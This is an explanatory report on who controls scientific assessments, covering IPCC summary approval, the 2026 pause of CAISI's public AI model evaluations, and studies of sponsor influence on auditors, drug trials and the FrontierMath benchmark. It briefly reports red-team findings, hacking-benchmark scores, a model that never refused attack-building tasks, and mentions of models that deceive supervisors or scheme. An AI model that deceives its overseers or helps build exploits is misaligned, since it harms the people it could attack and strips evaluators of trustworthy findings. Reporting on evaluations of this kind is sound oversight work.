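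The procedure depends on having governments with a range of interests in the room, but by the last day most delegates from developing countries had left to catch their flights. When Brazil's delegate left, he pointed out that no South American country would remain, and no African delegates were left either. Absent countries had to rely on the courtesy of those still present. The remaining governments informally agreed not to change the text unless absolutely necessary. Earlier, when the scientists proposed replacing a list of vulnerable places with a general phrase, Norway and others objected that it would be wrong to delete the mention of small island states after many of their delegates had gone home.

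### Who has influence in the room

Hughes used IISD's reports to count how often each government featured in the three working-group approvals of 2021 and 2022. About 30 governments took an active part, compared with the roughly 100 that attend a typical session. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent of the recorded interventions, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. Most countries that attend synthesis approvals average one delegate, who cannot be in the plenary and a contact group at the same time.

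The number of interventions is only a rough guide to influence. Experienced delegates know the rules, remember what wording settled an earlier dispute, and have the chairs' trust. David Warrilow, who led Britain's delegation for many years, often proposed wording that others accepted. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led Saudi Arabia's delegation, was better known for delay. In 1995 his delegation skipped a meeting where others worked out a compromise with the scientists, then objected to it in the plenary.

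The chairs can also shape the outcome by choosing the order of business, deciding who will preside over each dispute, and releasing the revised draft only shortly before the session, which leaves governments less time to prepare objections. As the deadline approaches, everyone becomes more willing to settle. This helps the scientists if the remaining objections are minor, but it helps a determined objector even more, because deleting a paragraph is the quickest way to end an argument about it.

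Developed countries also have an advantage before the plenary because their scientists write much of the draft. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of the authors who drafted the working-group summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments. Hughes sees approval partly as a chance for other countries to contest how this group has framed the subject. A delegate from Bolivia may see overdue balance in an intervention that a Harvard economist considers obstruction. The dispute over country groups probably involved some of both.

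### What approval costs and what it buys

The record suggests that governments distort these summaries mainly by leaving things out and making clear statements vague. There are exceptions. At the 2007 approval session on impacts, a lead author reportedly walked out when the stated certainty of a finding was lowered after China and Saudi Arabia objected, although Hughes notes that accounts differ. That year, the two countries also tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming.

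The main protection against omission is the underlying report, which governments cannot edit line by line. Anyone who suspects that a summary is missing something can check the report. This works well for researchers and journalists with time to spare, but few ministers will search a thousand pages for a figure that the summary doesn't mention. The 2014 summary also lost the references they could have used to find the missing material.

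The longer report can also be at risk. In 2023, after delegates had cut a sentence from the synthesis summary, Saudi Arabia wanted it cut from the longer synthesis report too. An author answered that the scientists had dropped it from the summary only to save space. Switzerland pointed out that the summary must be based on the longer report, but the longer report does not have to match the summary. If every sentence cut from the summary were also cut from the longer report, readers could no longer compare the two to see what had been removed.

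In return, the IPCC gets governments' assent, which has real benefits that are hard to measure. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014), written by three IPCC authors, argues that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the procedure, is more sceptical and concludes that governments sometimes make the reports less useful for policy. Approval also doesn't bind governments afterwards. In 2018 they approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it at the UN climate talks, though they did not get it withdrawn.

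Line-by-line government approval is a reasonable trade-off for a document meant to give treaty negotiators a common starting point, but it would be a bad one if the public could read only the approved summary.

### Two international reports on AI

AI now has two international bodies that assess the science for governments, and neither uses line-by-line approval.

The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report surveys evidence about what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways to manage them, but does not recommend policies. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts.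 Under the report's rules, the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content, so governments can request changes but can't require them. The UK government still has a practical role in producing the report, because UK AISI provides its secretariat.

The United States took part in the first full edition, published in January 2025, but did not back the second. Bengio confirmed this to *Time*, which reported that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and that their reasons for not backing the report were unclear. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have continued to take part and delayed approval of any sentence it disliked. Here it could only withhold its endorsement, and the report was published anyway. The writers kept control of their conclusions but lost the support of the government with the most influence over leading AI companies.

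The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution gives governments no right to approve the text. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the members can still write what they think.

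Governments have more influence over who sits on the UN panel and what it studies. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The resolution also restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI, so governments excluded a major subject in advance. In February 2026 the assembly approved the first 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Governments may be more willing to listen to a panel that most of them chose, but the vote did not commit any of them to its findings.

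Both bodies therefore trust their writers more than the IPCC does. This avoids the delays of joint approval, but no one can tell a sceptical minister that the minister's own government has already agreed to a particular sentence in either report.

### Why a single test needs stronger protection

The IPCC's safeguards work because its scientists assess studies that are already published. When delegates remove a finding from the summary, the studies and the underlying chapter remain public, and the scientists can publish the deleted figure in a journal. Outsiders usually cannot repeat an evaluation of an unreleased AI model, so if the sponsor removes the conclusion, the public may have no other source for it.

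IPCC authors are also unpaid and mostly have careers elsewhere, so they risk less by offending a delegation than an evaluator does by offending a developer.

Evaluators reporting on a single test could borrow one part of the IPCC's procedure by keeping control of the full report and separating it from any negotiated summary. If a government or company wanted softer wording in the summary, readers could at least compare it with the full report. The full report would sometimes need redactions, but it would have to include the evaluator's own conclusion, since readers cannot find that anywhere else.

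Independent syntheses cannot make up for the loss of individual findings. In 2023, when observers wanted the IPCC to mention military emissions, Lee answered that the synthesis could include only what was in the working groups' reports. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar limit. Its writers have full control over the text, but they cannot assess a test result that a developer or government has withheld.

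## What happened when the White House stopped the US testing centre's reports

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. House investigators could compare Cooney's edits with the scientists' drafts, but nobody outside the government has seen CAISI's unpublished findings. Outsiders can only compare the reports CAISI published before the pause with those it has published since.

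### What CAISI published before the pause

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The Biden administration founded the centre, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it under its new name in 2025. It tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, tests foreign models, and writes guidance on testing.

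Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provides $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. AI companies and other parts of the US government have no legal duty to listen to CAISI.

The centre has published findings about American models before. In late 2024, under its old name, it released the results of pre-release tests that it and its British counterpart had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After it became CAISI, most of its published model evaluations were of Chinese models. It reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, using American models for comparison. NIST lists a notice about CAISI's work with leading American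 developers, but no full evaluation of an American model from the year between the renaming and the pause.

This imbalance has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them or publish the results. It needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, and developers want confidentiality in return. Whatever the reason, there was no steady supply of public findings on American models for the pause to interrupt.

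NIST had also left an AI report unpublished before. In an October 2024 red-teaming exercise, researchers attacked several AI systems to look for flaws and discovered 139 new ways to make them misbehave. A separate NIST programme, not CAISI, ran the exercise. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never released its report on it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST had withheld this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If Wired's sources are right, NIST's managers suppressed the findings without being ordered to.

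In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

### What the executive order says

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to do two main things.

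They had to create a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

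The three agencies must consult several officials, including NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI or require any agency to stop publishing. The classified tests cover only hacking, so the order gives no reason to classify a finding about biological weapons or about a model that deceives its supervisors.

The order is ambiguous about who controls the results. It tells officials to develop the tests and determine the threshold, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, read this as letting the director decide when to share assessments. But the threshold is the only thing the order has just told officials to "determine", so the director may control only that. Either way, the order provides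 for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention the public.

### The instruction to stop

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account.

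CAISI would continue to test models and share results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

The account therefore rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders do not know exactly what the officials told CAISI to withhold or for how long. But other reporting supports the account. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and that two people familiar with its work said testing had continued.

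Without the centre's reports, the public soon had less information about a government decision on an American model. On June 12, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) said this appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence.

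If the tests supported the restriction, publishing the conclusion would have helped the government defend it. If they did not, Anthropic's customers had good reason to want to know.

### Senator Budd's request

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on June 26, the day after a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

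The headline of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), left out the qualification.

Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and make the American AI industry more competitive, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He also supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, so his letter is hard to dismiss as partisan opposition. But the published work he cited was about Chinese models, so the administration could satisfy much of his request without releasing any findings about American ones.

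### What came back

Three weeks after his letter, CAISI published a report on a Chinese model. More followed:

| Publication | When | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | A Chinese model from Z.ai |
| Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, with UK AISI | July 2026 | A Chinese model from Moonshot AI |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on August 14, 2026 | A Chinese model from Z.ai |
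| Practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing | After CAISI's 2026 renaming | General guidance |
| Draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people with a task | After CAISI's 2026 renaming; comments due by February 22, 2027 | General guidance |

Both guidance documents use the phrase "super intelligence" or its initials. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, comes from the same change.

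In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is true of the work that matters most to American customers, but not of everything the centre does. NIST's list shows no evaluation since June whose main subject is an American model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does include American models, as a yardstick. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out. It found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

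One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning them into working attacks. According to an appendix, Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57 per cent of the available targets, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5, 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2.

These numbers are useful, but they are closer to raw results than to a finding about the American models. The report does not say whether Mythos Preview is dangerous, how confident CAISI is about the model's abilities, or how an attacker might get past its safeguards. It mentions the American models to show how far behind the Chinese model is.

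CAISI (2026) says it completed the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. The report's cover is dated July 8, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone updated at least that figure after July 8. That update is trivial, but readers cannot tell who else read the text during those nine days or whether anyone asked for other changes.

### What the Chinese reports leave out

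CAISI's reports on Chinese models may be selective too. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 about news reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. The GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with those news reports, since it has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards, but none on censorship or propaganda.

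Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI narrowed its scope and stopped running those tests, or ran them and withheld the results.

This omission complicates the suspicion that the government publishes whatever makes American products look better, because a finding that a Chinese model repeats party propaganda would have done that. Officials may have left it out for diplomatic reasons, or CAISI may have had too few staff, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

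### How well the stated reasons fit

The government's security worry is serious and can justify withholding attack methods. It is much less convincing as an explanation of what CAISI withheld and what it released.

The Journal named Mythos when it described officials' fears. Five weeks later, CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking tests. It ran the tests with the model's system-level safeguards (outer filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, so the scores show more of what the model can do than an ordinary user would see. If officials thought that merely ranking American models by hacking ability was too dangerous, they should have removed the scores.

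CAISI's decision to publish the Kimi K3 assessment is also hard to reconcile with a general fear of helping attackers. Khanna's letter quotes the assessment's finding that safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Kimi K3 is downloadable, so its developer cannot repair the copies already in use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can fix their best models. After a short delay for repairs, a warning about an American model would therefore usually be safer to publish than the one about Kimi K3.

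A defender of the policy could reply that attackers learn little from a public report on a downloadable model, because they can test it themselves, but would gain more from details of weaknesses in the best American models, which are more capable. That is a fair reason to publish less detail about American models, but it does not explain why the government could not release a short conclusion with the methods removed.

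The other stated reason for pausing CAISI's reports applied only while the government carried out the executive order. In early August, the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework the order required. No evaluation of an American model followed, although parts of the order may still have been unfinished.

Confidentiality would explain which reports were published better than either stated reason. CAISI resumed publishing reports on models that it could download and for which it needed no company's permission. The executive order also promises developers "nondisclosure requirements" in return for early access. But the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show that a developer's confidentiality does not have to prevent all publication. If American companies are now refusing consent, CAISI could say so without revealing confidential information.

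Some findings on American models still reach the public from Britain. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported its discoveries privately. Either way, Americans who wanted to know what government testers had found in these models had to rely on a British institute's work, as described by the companies themselves.

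### The secret testing framework

The framework could have settled some of these questions. It was due on August 1, and the White House said it had met the deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News.

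Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the tests secret. The hacking tasks need to stay private, but companies and attackers could gain little from knowing who approves a public summary or how long a reviewer may delay it. Unless the rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether an official who blocks a report is following the framework or ignoring it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. Hale (2026) reported the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with allegations that the framework could hide corruption, which no document released so far proves.

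The government's first response was 132 pages long, nearly all blanked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages disclosed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, argued that keeping the criteria among a few powerful people invites abuse, as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

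The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who runs that office, was also among the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

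Blanking out these pages is redaction only in the most literal sense, because readers can see that something is missing but have no conclusion to judge.

### Questions that Commerce did not answer

Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departure of CAISI's directors, the removal of the testing agreements from the website, and the block on model assessments. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and set a deadline of September 1.

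In a letter of October 16, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years and had failed to produce "a single responsive document". She gave the department until November 6. The announcement, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), does not mention CAISI, so it shows how Commerce treats her committee's questions in general, but not that the department is hiding a particular evaluation.

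Khanna and Lofgren were in the House minority, whose members cannot issue subpoenas on their own. The investigation of the climate edits took well over a year, even though a Republican chairman supported it from the start. The CAISI questions have some Republican support, from Budd, but his letter asked for future publication and did not demand any records.

That August, Commerce also dropped its rules' commitment to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

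### Directors and the line to the White House

CAISI has had little stable leadership to resist outside pressure. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, then took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

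The Associated Press reported that month that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. This account is therefore less certain than one supported by a published order or a named witness.

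Critics told the agency they feared that the White House would politicize decisions about hacking and biological weapons, and that somebody might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. They had some grounds for this, because officials had already removed one director and stopped a class of reports, and people at the White House had an interest in how the public saw Anthropic and American AI in general.

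Others argued, also plausibly, that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had played only a peripheral part in the decision on Mythos and Fable, and a tester that officials ignore does little good even if it can write freely. Closer ties might have put its results in front of the people who made that decision. The centre could also use the money, since the Associated Press put its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

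The hopeful reading explains why the White House should hear CAISI's findings, but not why it should control their release. CAISI could brief the president's advisers every day and still publish its own conclusions. That separation is harder to protect when the arrangement is informal. A formal arrangement would at least identify who may ask for changes and leave a record of the requests, whereas a scientist who gets a phone call may not know whether it is a suggestion or an order.

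### No evidence of a rewritten conclusion

No draft, email or witness has so far shown that an official changed the conclusion of a CAISI report. Khanna, Budd and the critics quoted by the Associated Press did not allege that anyone had. The critics feared what the new arrangement might allow.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also includes findings that someone trying to make Chinese AI look bad might have cut. It found that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, which seemed more resistant to them than other open-weight models. It also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack. CAISI explained how it had set up the tests and warned that people running the model on their own computers could remove its safeguards.

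That is modest evidence of honest reporting on a Chinese model, in a case where CAISI's managers and the White House had little reason to object to the main result. It doesn't show how they would treat a report that embarrassed an American company or contradicted a presidential decision.

The documented harm is that findings have been withheld. According to Transformer, CAISI has continued to test American models, but the public has received none of its conclusions about them. Whether this amounts to selective publication depends on what the unpublished results contain. If CAISI found that American safeguards work well, readers of its reports on Chinese models have roughly the right impression. If it found serious weaknesses, those readers know that Chinese models block fewer dangerous biological questions than American ones, but not how easily someone could get past the American safeguards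 too.

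## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator

White House officials had to tell CAISI to stop publishing, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator may influence the findings without saying anything, because an evaluator who wants the next contract can guess which findings would put that contract at risk. This influence leaves no marked-up draft for investigators to find, so researchers have to detect it by comparing what people report when different parties choose and pay them.

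### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that made this comparison. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

A 1996 court order required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

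The court had added safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm for filing an inaccurate report.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants could reportedly buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

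The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
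- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Under those rules, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for dust from their chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 per cent of readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where someone inventing a number might put it to avoid attention.

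| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports by about 80 per cent, though they did not end them. Better audit firms cannot explain the difference, because some firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the researchers had assigned them. (A stricter comparison, which set these firms' readings against the repeat checks, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.)

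About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behaviour. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

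The finding that pollution fell is less certain than the finding on false reports, because part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### Which of the four changes worked

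The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show that paying auditors from a central fund would have worked alone. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise at the other plants. That suggests the bonus made a difference, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had checked their work there. Higher pay alone probably did little, because without the checks an audit firm could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

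Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If a fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors could win work by being lenient. If a regulator assigned auditors but paid them less than an audit cost, they would still have to skip measurements. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a good report.

The last two changes would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer checking a pollution audit can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI evaluations are much harder to repeat, and many of their findings depend on judgement. Evaluators who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team might learn to write what they expected that team to write. Paying for accuracy would work much better for a hacking test with a definite score than for an opinion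 on whether a model is scheming.

Compulsory audits also did not reach every plant in Gujarat. About three in ten filed no report in a typical year, although the regulator could close them for it, and there were signs that the plants that had polluted most under the old rules were especially likely not to file. Even honest auditors cannot report on plants or AI models they never see.

The researchers warned that their results might not apply to other industries, but the problem also occurs outside Gujarat. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

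### Industry money in medical research

Medicine has much more evidence on whether it matters who pays, though most of it comes from comparing existing studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. These papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

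The main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27 per cent more common in studies sponsored by the manufacturer than in others. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
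| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that it includes both no effect of sponsorship and an effect in either direction.

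The last row of the table draws on only six papers, but it is the most relevant to AI evaluations. In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the studies' own numbers less often. The distortion was partly in the interpretation, which is also the hardest part of an AI evaluation for outsiders to check.

Poor methods did not explain the pattern. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly and keeping track of them, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader with a standard checklist would have found little wrong with them. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate" these biases, and wanted assessments of drug studies to take funding sources into account.

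Company-funded trials may also favor the company's drug for more innocent reasons. A company may mainly fund trials of drugs it already has reason to think will work. It may also compare its drug with a weak rival, which makes the result less useful but not false. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of cholesterol-lowering statins, reported that few earlier comparisons of trials by funding source had adjusted for differences in trial design.

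Sponsors do not always get the more flattering results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal studies and found larger benefits in those without industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to spend millions on human trials needs an accurate answer. AI developers have a similar interest in accurate private tests of their own models, but they have more reason to want a flattering result when customers or regulators will read it.

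### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with the main rival explanations by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different funders. All the trials were double-blind and tested antidepressants or antipsychotics.

The drug company Wyeth, for example, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

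Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it faced the same competitors without the maker's involvement. Companies tended to test better drugs and pick weaker competitors, but this comparison removed both effects.

Most of the remaining gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in patients, doses and length of treatment explained little, though the data may not have captured some differences in design. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other research practices were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

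Money therefore seems to have changed the published record mainly through selective publication, which did not require researchers to falsify measurements. An AI developer could produce the same effect by commissioning five evaluations and mentioning only the three with the most favorable results.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. High figures are unsurprising among the most cited trials, because doctors mostly cite trials of treatments that work. The gap between the two groups could also reflect differences in the treatments tested.

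### The FrontierMath dispute

Research on funding in AI is at a much earlier stage, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases. One of the best-documented cases involves FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024 as a way to measure AI models.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve about 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for its support. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying. To keep the problems secret, they had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing them by email, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

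Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement or share the problems with anyone else. Epoch was also finalizing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

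Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. Epoch also said that OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train models on the material. Critics replied that OpenAI could gain an advantage without breaking that promise. A company that can run a private test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score.

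No evidence emerged that Epoch had changed a score for OpenAI, and Epoch published an embarrassing result about the company while OpenAI was paying it. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI had originally stated (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The gap does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because OpenAI's earlier test had used a version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

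OpenAI did not stop hiring Epoch as a result. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two pieces of work for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data. It also lists work that year for the EU's AI Office and for Google DeepMind, which had Epoch evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. An evaluator with several rival customers has less to lose by annoying one of them, although the page omits the size of these contracts and may omit work worth less than $30,000.

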